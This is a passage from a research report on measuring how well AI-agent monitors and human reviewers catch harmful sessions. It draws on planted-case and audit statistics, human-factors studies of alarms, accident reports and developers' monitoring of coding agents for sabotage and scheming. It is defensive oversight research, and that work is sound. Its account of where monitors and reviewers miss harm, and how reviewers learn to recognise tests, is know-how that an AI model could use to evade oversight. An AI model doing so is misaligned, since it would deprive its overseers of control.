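| Debugging exercise | No improvement, and possibly some harm | Exercise cases only |

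## Planted test cases and random audits

A developer that never learns what happened in ordinary sessions can still get two estimates that the alert log doesn't provide. It can plant harmful sessions of its own in the traffic and count how many the monitor and the reviewers catch, which gives an estimate of the hit rate. It can also have people read a random sample of unflagged sessions, which gives an upper limit on how many problems the monitor could be missing.

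### Estimating the hit rate from planted cases

Suppose a developer plants 50 harmful sessions and the monitor flags 40 of them. The estimated hit rate is 80%, but luck could account for part of that figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. (Intervals of this kind contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests.) Planting ten times as many sessions, with 400 of 500 flagged, would narrow the interval to about 76% to 83%, roughly a third of its earlier width.

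The estimate holds only for cases like those the developer planted. Suppose 40 of the 50 were password thefts, of which the monitor flagged 38, and 10 were slow sabotage, of which it flagged 2. The overall figure is 80%, but the monitor catches 95% of one kind and 20% of the other. If half of the real harmful sessions are sabotage, its real hit rate is about 58%, and if four-fifths are, it is 35%. Reporting the results by type avoids this mistake, though the sabotage rate is very rough because it is based on only 10 cases, with an interval from about 6% to 51%. The developer also can't plant kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't thought of.

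A planted session can also test the reviewer if it looks like any other alert in the queue. If the monitor flags 80% of planted sessions and the reviewer escalates 70% of those, together they catch 56%. The developer should record the results of both steps, because either one could be responsible for a low total.

### Limiting the number of misses with a random audit

Suppose reviewers read 300 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If a share *x* of all unflagged sessions were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be

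(1 − *x*)^*n*

With *x* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of unflagged sessions are harmful. When a sample contains no harmful sessions, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit.

One per cent of 100,000 sessions is about 1,000 harmful ones. In the worked example, the monitor flagged 8 harmful sessions and missed 2. After a clean audit of 300 sessions, the developer still couldn't rule out that the monitor had missed 1,000, which would put its hit rate below 1%. The table shows what larger clean samples would establish.

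| Unflagged sessions read, all harmless | Harmful sessions the monitor could still have missed | Hit rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | About 100 | 7% |
| 31,000 | About 8 | 50% |

Reading 31,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take one person about three years. Even then, the audit might not come back with zero misses, because a sample of that size would include at least one of the two real misses about half the time. With 2 misses in about 99,500 silent sessions, a reviewer would find, on average, one miss per 50,000 or so sessions read.

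Random audits are much better at measuring common problems. If 1% of sessions broke some minor rule without the monitor detecting it, an audit of 300 sessions would include about three examples. For rare problems, planting test cases requires far fewer sessions. Fifty planted sessions would immediately reveal that a monitor had crashed, while an audit of 3,000 random sessions would probably miss the failure.

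A developer can also sample unevenly, for example by reading the 1,000 unflagged sessions with the highest suspicion scores and 300 of the rest. Each harmful session found in the first group then counts as one miss, and each found in the second counts as about 330. This should turn up more misses for the same effort, but it provides little information about the sessions the monitor scored as least suspicious, which may be where the worst misses are. A fully random sample can also serve as the independent second list in the overlap estimate described earlier.

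These figures assume that auditors judge every session correctly. An auditor who mistook one harmless session in 1,000 for a harmful one would produce about 50 false finds in 50,000 sessions, alongside one real find. Auditors may also miss the harmful session when they review it, and experiments on visual search suggest that its rarity makes this more likely.

### People miss rare targets

The 2025 paper *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Something similar happens when people watch a stream of events. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, a trade-press report, describes simulated video surveillance in which participants missed about 45% of threats when there were two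 in two hours and 25% when there were 25.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the idea that people miss rare targets because they want more evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from harmless items showed no reliable change. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

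Telling people the answer after every case increased the shift in their threshold by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues describe two tasks, spotting road hazards and spotting cancerous blood cells, in which rarity shifted people's threshold only if they got feedback. Summaries after each block had no reliable effect, but the estimates for summaries all come from one publication.

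Supplying more outcomes may therefore not be enough to solve an operator's problem. An auditor who is told "correct, harmless" a thousand times in a row may become less likely to catch the next harmful session than one who is told nothing. The experiments used images rather than agent transcripts, and most of their rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, so the size of the effect at a rate of 1 in 50,000 is unknown.

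Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection of rare targets. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the design in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Ten times during the search, they got a block of 40 images, half with targets, and were told the answers. They therefore saw about 200 planted targets and 20 real ones.

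With the bursts, participants missed no more of the rare targets than they did when half the images contained one. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same, which means they had become more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. Two later studies, of professional baggage screeners and of cytologists looking for cervical cancer, found that bursts improved sensitivity as well. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

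Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether scattering planted targets through a task works as well as presenting them in a single burst. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. They got no feedback on the 250 real trials, a tenth of which contained a T. Half of the students also got 50 planted trials at random points, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The other half got the planted trials in a single burst. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the planted trials, with no significant increase in false alarms and no significant difference between the two methods.

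A further experiment with 81 students tested whether the feedback was necessary by giving only some of them feedback on the planted trials. Across both groups, detection of real targets rose from 69% to 74% when the experimenters added planted ones, and the rise did not differ significantly between the groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because the students who got it found more targets overall. That difference is hard to interpret, because it includes results from a control block that about half of the students would have finished before getting any feedback.

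The participants in these experiments did the detecting themselves, without an automatic monitor. Their closest equivalent is a reviewer or auditor reading transcripts, so the results bear on how well that person detects harm rather than on what they believe about the monitor. The results suggest that an audit sample should include some planted harmful sessions. If auditors find 14 of 20 planted sessions, they probably catch about 70% of such cases. Finding no other harm in a sample of 300 would then limit the harmful share to about 1.4%, instead of the 1% that would apply if auditors caught every case.

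### Threat images in real baggage

Airports have used planted cases for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) software in X-ray machines inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images that security screeners inspect. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains how TIP works. For cabin bags, the machine adds a fictional item at a random position in the image of a passenger's real bag. For hold baggage, where screeners usually can't see the passengers, it can show an image of an entirely fictional bag. The machine then displays a message showing whether the screener found the planted item. In cabin screening, it also displays a message when a screener raises an alarm on a bag with no planted item.

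*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) gives two reasons for using TIP besides measuring performance. Screeners see threats more often, and they get regular feedback, which they otherwise lack because they hardly ever encounter a real bomb. The US Transportation Security Administration also says, on its page *Threat Image Projection*, that the images keep officers "focused and attentive".

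Public evidence for these benefits is thin, and the US government restricts access to its TIP results. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection improved at airports with TIP compared with airports without it, though the airports may have differed in other ways. Screeners in that research also said the system made their work more engaging. The argument about motivation is mostly indirect. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research showing that feedback motivates people and that motivation improves performance, but they did not test whether TIP has that effect.

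TIP also plants threats far less often than the laboratory bursts did, though still much more often than real threats occur. Hofer and Schwaninger studied systems that planted one image per 50 cabin bags and one per 30 hold bags. One in 50 is 2%, the rate Wolfe and colleagues used for their *rare* condition.

TIP is better supported as a measuring tool, although its reliability depends on the images. Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's hit rate on even days with their hit rate on odd days. If the test measures a lasting skill, the two should be closely related. Among 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was only 0.19 over one month and 0.33 over seven. Nearly all of these screeners caught almost every planted threat, so the small differences between them were mostly chance. Among 74 hold-baggage screeners, who had a harder set of images, the correlation was 0.70 over one month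 and above 0.9 over six months or more. Planted cases that are too easy would likewise not show which reviewers need help.

A hit rate alone can also make people who raise too many alarms look better than they are. Cabin screeners raised alarms on anywhere from 0% to 19% of ordinary bags. Those alarms aren't all false, because the software records the discovery of a real weapon in the same way as a false alarm. In the hold-baggage system, half of the planted bags were harmless, so false alarms could be counted properly. A developer testing reviewers should probably plant harmless sessions too.

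With enough data, planted cases can show when people's performance declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which busy screeners' TIP hit rate began to fall after ten minutes and fell faster as the shift went on.

Such a programme takes considerable upkeep. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that nearly 14% of US airports had submitted no TIP results in 2013. Software problems had kept TIP switched off on some new machines, and staff had to collect the results from older ones by hand. TSA also adjusts its image library, replacing images that nearly everybody spots and reconsidering those that many people miss. This is sensible for training, but a change in the average score could then come from the images instead of the screeners.

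### Practising with a faulty aid

In a 2008 experiment by a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered rare, planted failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more than those who had only been told it could fail. But the training did not eliminate complacency, as participants still checked less than they needed to and some followed a wrong diagnosis.

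In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. During training, some of the 24 participants experienced such misses, while the others were only told that they might happen. Those who had experienced misses were afterwards less complacent about the alarm and less likely to overlook a problem because the alarm was silent. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as uncritically as the others did, and were just as likely to act on a wrong one.

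So people seem to have learned that the particular function they had seen fail was fallible, not that the aid was fallible in general. Becker and colleagues found similarly narrow learning in visual search. When students looked for both Ts and Os and all of the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. If a developer trained reviewers only on planted sessions that the monitor had missed, they might become warier when the monitor raised no alert, but no more critical of a confident, mistaken alert.

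In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected them more than trouble-free experience did. Failures are therefore an efficient way to teach people about an aid, but it is easy to use too many. In a debugging exercise run by He and colleagues, the AI was wrong half the time, and participants' reliance on it afterwards was, if anything, worse. The Berlin experiments mainly measured checking and errors, and people can check more without their reliance becoming better calibrated.

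A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias (the tendency to follow an aid's errors), even in experts. The Berlin results don't really contradict this, since some errors decreased and others were unaffected.

### Cases that look artificial

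If planted cases look different from real ones, people's performance on them may be a poor predictor of their performance on real cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. After adjusting for the extra misses in the sample, about a quarter of the images had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. About a quarter showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems.

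Screeners at this airport caught 88% of TIP images, and some of that success may come from images that were too easy. Another analysis by Swiss researchers found that badly aligned threats were easier to detect, but such faults had only a small effect compared with other features of the image.

Much of the problem was avoidable. Screeners found faults or implausible scenes in 65% of the images where the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it had added one to a bag. A developer could likewise plant misbehaviour in the middle of a long, messy session of real work rather than writing a short transcript in which little else happens. It could then ask reviewers to pick out the planted sessions from a mix of planted and real ones. If they do no better than chance, the cases are realistic enough for testing reviewers, though a monitor that is a language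 model might still detect differences that people miss.

### Raising the apparent base rate

Planting cases makes problems look more common than they are. At TIP's rate of one in 50, a developer would add about 10 harmful sessions to the 508 alerts in the worked example, raising the share of alerts for harmful sessions, real or planted, from 1.6% to 3.5%. To reach the 25% share of targets in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the developer would have to add about 160, or 20 for every real one. Reviewers who didn't know which sessions were planted would greatly overestimate how often the monitor's alerts point to real harm.

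For detection, though, planted cases are useful largely because they make problems seem more common. If Becker and colleagues are right, planting works mainly because people who come to expect a type of target look first at items that resemble it. The developer can keep reviewers' beliefs accurate by identifying each planted case after they respond and by excluding planted cases from the positive predictive value it reports.

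Chen and Howe's experiments suggest that telling people about planted targets need not spoil the effect. They compared ordinary double reading, in which two people search every image, with a scheme in which one person searches it and spends the time saved on images with planted targets. They told participants in advance that they had added these targets to make targets more common, because professional radiologists would soon work this out. Even so, participants took longer before deciding that an image was clear, 23 seconds instead of 14, and the hit rate rose.

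But false alarms also rose, and the evidence for better sensitivity was weak, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 people searching, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their task was so clear-cut that people hardly made any. Reading transcripts is more ambiguous, so a developer should expect planted cases to cause some extra false alarms. These are worth accepting if one missed sabotage matters more than a few hours of wasted investigation.

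### Learning to recognise the tests

Operators who know they are being tested may learn to detect the test. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could start looking for the telltale faults of TIP images instead of for weapons. TSA's covert tests, in which people in plain clothes try to carry forbidden items through a checkpoint, provide better evidence of this kind of problem. Local staff normally run these tests, but in 2015 TSA also had a contractor run them at 40 airports. According to TSA officials, screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

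The likely reason is that local officials had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. This was a problem at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted, and one small airport resorted to new recruits, National Guard members and FBI staff. The gap between the contractor's results and the local ones later narrowed, which TSA credits to better communication with the people running the local tests. The results are secret, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95%. That is far higher than the 12% of TIP images that screeners missed at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, even allowing for different countries and very different tests.

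Reviewers could also learn what the planted cases have in common without identifying any of them as a test. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 80% of planted targets were of one kind and 20% of the other. Eye-tracking showed that the 32 students looked first at items that resembled the more common planted target. They did not inspect significantly more items than before, so the planting had changed where they searched more than how thoroughly they searched. A reviewer who keeps seeing planted password thefts may likewise go straight to the lines where an agent handles passwords and skim the rest.

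Operators could vary the planted cases, though Becker and colleagues doubt that airports could plant every type of threat often enough to help. They suggest that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might prompt screeners to look for weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this. Until someone does, a developer would be wise to keep some types of misbehaviour out of training, plant them only in tests, and have people outside the review team write those tests. The difference between reviewers' scores on familiar and unfamiliar types would then show how much they had learned about the tests rather than about harm.

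## Field studies and accident reports

Field researchers study people who have worked with a monitor for years and whose mistakes can kill someone, whereas students who watch a simulated plant for an hour have little to lose and no history with its alarm. But field researchers rarely know how many problems the monitor missed, so they can't tell whether the staff's overall opinion of it is right. They also can't randomly assign people to good and bad monitors. If staff respond slowly where false alarms are common, the false alarms may be the cause, or something else, such as very sick patients, may cause both the false alarms and the slow responses.

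Workplaces also differ in how much staff can see for themselves. An air traffic controller can see the aircraft that the alerting software tracks, while a reviewer of AI agents may see only the sessions the monitor flags. This difference seems to matter at least as much as the number of false alarms.

### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

On parts of the British railway, software called Automated Route Setting (ARS) sets the routes for trains and the order in which late trains go. ARS isn't a monitor, because it acts instead of raising alerts, but signallers still have to judge when to leave it alone. It doesn't show which route it will set next. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied 21 signallers in four signalling centres, all with at least five years' experience of ARS. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes.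 The signallers then rated their agreement with 19 statements, such as "I understand how ARS works".

The signallers behaved very differently even at the same workstation with nearly the same traffic. They spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening and between 16% and 73% just monitoring. They agreed that ARS performs well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption, so they had opinions about when to rely on it as well as how much.

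Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened most at each workstation with those who intervened least. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also trusted it more and found it more predictable. The two groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that in real safety-critical systems, understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability, which laboratory studies have usually found most important.

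The contrast with the laboratory is probably weaker than it looks. Every signaller rated the same software, so its reliability could hardly explain why their ratings differed. Experiments find large effects of reliability because they give different groups machines of differing reliability. The comparison also involved only 13 people. Across three kinds of behaviour and 19 statements, 9 of 57 tests were significant, when chance would produce about 3. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, although both days were trouble-free and spent at the same workstation, so a single observation is a weak basis for classifying anyone.

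The questionnaire also recorded whether signallers felt they understood ARS, which may differ from how well they actually understood it. Frequent intervention could also cause poor understanding rather than result from it, because a signaller who sets a route before ARS does never learns what ARS would have chosen.

### Air traffic controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

Conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to examine 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not tend to have more late or missing responses, or more actual losses of separation. This suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to ignore true ones, as they had taught participants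 in some of the laboratory experiments.

Their explanation is that controllers often act before the alert. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) found the same in a larger study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*. They matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings to recordings of what controllers said. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. They did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, or to 44% at facilities nearer airports. None of these unanswered alerts led to an operational error or deviation.

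Air traffic controllers hardly need an opinion about an alert, because they are already looking for conflicts on a radar screen and can check the alert with a glance. In the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the cry-wolf effect also nearly disappeared when students could check an alarm in eight seconds. The controllers' behavior therefore doesn't show that experienced staff are immune to false alarms. A reviewer who opens a session only when the monitor flags it has no similar display for checking the flag at a glance.

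The finding has other limits. Five facilities are very few for detecting a trend. Alerts matter most when the controller has overlooked a conflict, and those cases are a minority of the sample. The FAA requested Allendoerfer and colleagues' study because of several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Their report mentions an accident investigation that found someone had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

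Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, far more than the 47% that Wickens and colleagues called false. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. An alert is false if the aircraft would have stayed far enough apart anyway. It is a nuisance if it tells the controller nothing useful, which includes true alerts about conflicts that the controller is already resolving. Of two controllers with the same experience, one could therefore say that the alerts are right about half the time and the other that they are useful less than a fifth of the time. Anyone who surveys reviewers about a monitor would have to specify whether they are asking how often its alerts are correct or how often they are useful.

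In some systems, a much larger share of alerts is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace as false. These alerts occurred over 11 months, so the whole operation got a true alert about twice a year. The system's positive predictive value was 0.6%, lower than the 1.6% in the worked example of an AI monitor.

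### Nurses and bedside alarms

A nurse who hears an alarm from another room has to walk over to check it, which takes more effort than glancing at a radar screen. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in a room. Research assistants and physicians then reviewed the recordings to decide which alarms had required action. They judged that 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition had required action in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward.

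The researchers timed responses to potentially serious alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives average times from their statistical model and, for the ward, the raw results.

| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, slowest quarter took at least |
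|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled response times rise steadily, as expected from the cry-wolf effect, but the raw ward results are less consistent. After 80 or more alarms, the median response was the fastest of the three, yet a quarter of the responses took nearly an hour or longer. This looks more like a mixture of prompt responses and very long absences than nurses gradually losing faith in the monitor. Few patients had so many alarms, so one or two of them could account for most of the pattern.

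Bonafide and colleagues say their result is consistent with alarm fatigue but doesn't establish it. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the patient was. Four of the 36 nurses also said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

The same group did a second video study in 2017. According to PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), the average response took over 10 minutes and fewer than 1% of alarms needed action. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists influences on response time including time spent working, the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse, and fatigue. None of these is a belief about the monitor, so slow responses might reflect a shortage of nurses rather than a loss of trust in the alarms.

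Neither study measured what share of alarms nurses thought were real, but a smaller one covered their reasoning. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses and recorded 207 responses. When nurses heard an alarm from outside the room, they decided 67% of the time not to respond without further assessment. They most often cited something reassuring about the situation, such as a medical team already in the room. Nurses thought the patient needed an intervention in only 7% of the recorded responses.

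These nurses were using what else they knew to estimate the chance that each alarm mattered, which is more useful than the monitor's overall positive predictive value. If a doctor is standing beside the child, a nurse can reasonably ignore an alarm that would otherwise deserve a visit. The study doesn't show how often the nurses' judgments were wrong.

### Security analysts and alarms they mostly dismiss

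Of these workers, analysts in a security operations centre most resemble reviewers of AI agents. They work through a queue of alerts about an organisation's computers, gather evidence from logs, and decide whether each alert indicates an attack. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21 from seven centres.

The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false but staff still had to look at them. That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and others gave different ones. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

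The survey also shows that people know much less about misses than about false alarms. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and only 2 disagreed. When asked whether the tools frequently miss real events, 5 agreed, 6 disagreed and 9 were neutral. One would expect this from people who investigate alerts but seldom learn about events that didn't trigger one.

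Many of the "false" alarms were correct in a narrow sense. Analysts described *benign triggers*, where the monitor detects exactly what its designers wanted but the activity is legitimate. One company sold a "drop table", apparently a folding table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. Reviewers of AI agents will get many such alerts, for example when a user has asked an agent to delete files. A reviewer's estimate of the monitor's reliability could change greatly depending on whether they count these alerts as errors.

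Analysts distrusted some alarms more than others. They spoke of "respect" for alarms that combined several sources of evidence, and they valued rules they had written for their own network. They had little respect for commercial products that didn't show why an alarm had gone off. As with the signallers, understanding seems to have played a large part in trust. The analysts may also have been right that their own rules were more accurate, since these suited the network, but Alahmadi and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the rules or the commercial products.

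Some analysts escalated alarms they doubted. Those at firms that monitor other companies' networks feared looking incompetent, or getting the firm fined, if they didn't escalate an alarm that turned out to be real. The number of alarms they escalated would therefore have overstated their trust.

#### How often analysts judge correctly

An analyst's opinion of a monitor depends on how well they can tell a true alarm from a false one. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this skill in 12 analysts at a European security operations centre. The analysts got six cases from their own workplace, two real threats and four false alarms, and had about five minutes for each. They had their usual tools but couldn't confer.

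The analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), but gave a correct and useful explanation in only 22 of those 60. For instance, eleven analysts recognised a harmless alert about software developers' traffic, but only one could explain it. Some said it felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence predicted well who would explain a case well.

Excluding three blank answers, analysts dismissed a real threat 4 times in 23 and called a false alarm real 5 times in 46. Suppose reviewers made errors at these rates on the 508 alerts in the worked example, and nobody investigated further. They would confirm about 7 of the 8 real problems, but also about 54 of the 500 false alarms. Their log would list 61 problems as real, which gives a positive predictive value of 12% when the true value is 1.6%. Even a reviewer who kept a careful tally could therefore overestimate the monitor's positive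 predictive value more than sevenfold.

These error rates come from a few cases, and people might judge differently if nearly all alerts were false. The right answers weren't entirely clear either. Moosmann and colleagues class an alert about Windows connection checks as false, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because the machine should never have sent that traffic.

#### Analysts with an AI assistant

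Security centres have begun to use language models to investigate alerts. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent they built for a university's security centre, where two of them worked as analysts. The agent looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six other analysts used it on 108 real alerts over three months, but three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

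The analysts kept some or all of the draft's text in 98 cases but agreed with its verdict in only 72. Readers can work out from the paper's counts how the analysts changed the verdicts.

| AI's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

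When analysts overruled the AI, they almost always did so to rate an alert as less serious, often with good reason. In 15 of the 26 cases that they changed from uncertain to harmless, someone had used a tool that opens a tunnel through the network. The analysts knew that this is common among students, but the AI did not have that information.

But the analysts never overruled the AI in the 38 cases where it classified an alert as harmless. The records don't show whether this reliance was perfectly calibrated or the analysts missed some wrong verdicts, because they had seen the AI's draft before deciding and nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that they measured use and not accuracy.

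Being able to check the assistant persuaded analysts to use it. In its first four weeks, when it reported its findings only as text, they used it on three alerts. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and analysts used it on 105 more. The findings had been accurate before, but an analyst couldn't tell a real search result from an invented one without repeating the search. Only three alerts came before the change, so the comparison is rough. A screenshot also proves only what a page contained, and when the verdict is "harmless", what matters is whether the AI looked in the right places.

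In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which is based on interviews with 25 people who work in security centres, practitioners describe worrying less about false alarms and more about attacks that staff miss because they rely too much on a language model.

### Two accidents

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before anyone shut a backup valve, and much of the reactor core melted.

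The light worked as designed and was correct whenever the valve responded to its command, so operators could have watched it for years without discovering what it measured. A reviewer could similarly misread a screen that lists an action as "blocked" if the message records only that the monitor sent the order to block it.

The operators had an independent check on the valve in the temperature of the pipe beyond it, which was high, as it would be if the valve were open. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, they dismissed the reading because that valve or another one had been leaking and they were used to high temperatures there. The commission also found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

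On the Washington Metro, one monitor failed silently while a second raised alarms that staff had learned to treat as routine. The Metro detects trains with electrical circuits in the track. On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced a component of one circuit near Fort Totten station, and the circuit began failing to detect trains. This did no harm for five days, because trains had enough momentum to coast into the next section. On 22 June, a slower train stopped entirely within the faulty circuit's section. The control system treated the track as empty and let the following train approach at speed, and nine people died in the collision.

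The Metro's control centre had software that raised an alarm when a track circuit didn't register a passing train. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that thousands of track-circuit alarms came in every week and that staff no longer treated them as urgent. It also found that the Metro had developed a better circuit test after near-collisions in 2005 but failed to use it across the network. In this test, technicians lay a conductor across the rails to imitate a train. This planted test case could have exposed the fault without anyone having to pick one true alarm out of thousands.

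Accident reports are poor evidence of how often operators make such mistakes, because they leave out the many control rooms where staff ignored only false alarms. Investigators also know in hindsight which alarm mattered. Both accidents had other causes too, including poor training at Three Mile Island and neglected maintenance on the Metro. The reports are better evidence of how a mistaken belief can survive. In both cases, an indicator failed without triggering an alert of its own, and staff had an innocent explanation, based on past experience, for the evidence that could have corrected them.

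### Where field and laboratory agree and clash

Laboratory and field studies agree most closely on how the effort of checking affects operators' responses to alarms. Controllers can check an alert at a glance and show little sign of a cry-wolf effect. Nurses have to leave what they are doing, and they respond more slowly to patients with many needless alarms. Similarly, students in the chemical plant checked less when they had an extra task. Reviewers who need ten minutes to read a transcript are probably closer to the nurses than to the controllers, and the effect on them may be even stronger.

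The field studies and laboratory experiments differ on what people respond to. Laboratory alarms are usually all alike, so a student whose alarm is right 10% of the time has little besides that figure to judge it by. Nurses and analysts sort alarms by type and circumstance, and can dismiss the one about folding tables while still trusting the rest. A low overall positive predictive value may therefore do less harm in practice than the experiments suggest, provided that staff can recognise the useless alerts, but it may do more if a real problem resembles a type they have learned to dismiss, as it did on the Metro.

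Beliefs about misses also seem to differ. The students in Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, who could see the gauges, underrated good alarms. Many of the security practitioners, who usually can't see what their tools have missed, had no firm view. Reviewers are in much the same position.

There is little field evidence on whether experienced operators' beliefs about reliability are accurate. The signallers rated software whose error rate nobody had measured, and the analyst who said "99%" had no count to check that figure against. The hospital researchers established which alarms needed action by reviewing thousands of them on video, but they didn't ask the nurses to guess the result.

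## What AI developers report about their monitors and reviewers

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that had been running for only five months, so its reviewers had far less experience to draw on than the nurses and signallers. Most public information about such reviewers comes from the developers that employ them, which publish alert counts and some test results but rarely enough data to calculate a hit rate on real traffic.

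### A thousand alerts in five months

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor for the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use. The monitor was built on the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking and read each session within 30 minutes of its end. It had access to the user's messages, the agent's actions and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level and alerted staff.

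Over the five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. It rated about 1,000 of them moderate in severity, and staff responsible for safety oversight and security incidents reviewed these. No real session received the highest rating, which is meant for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own aims.

OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to the 50 or so sessions a week that people review at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's risk report. But Anthropic's monitors flag about 1% of the relevant traffic, whereas OpenAI's alerts amount to at most 1 in 20,000 sessions. The figures probably don't count the same thing, since OpenAI's leave out any low-severity flags. The similar workloads could be a coincidence, or both developers may be limiting what reviewers see to what they have time to read.

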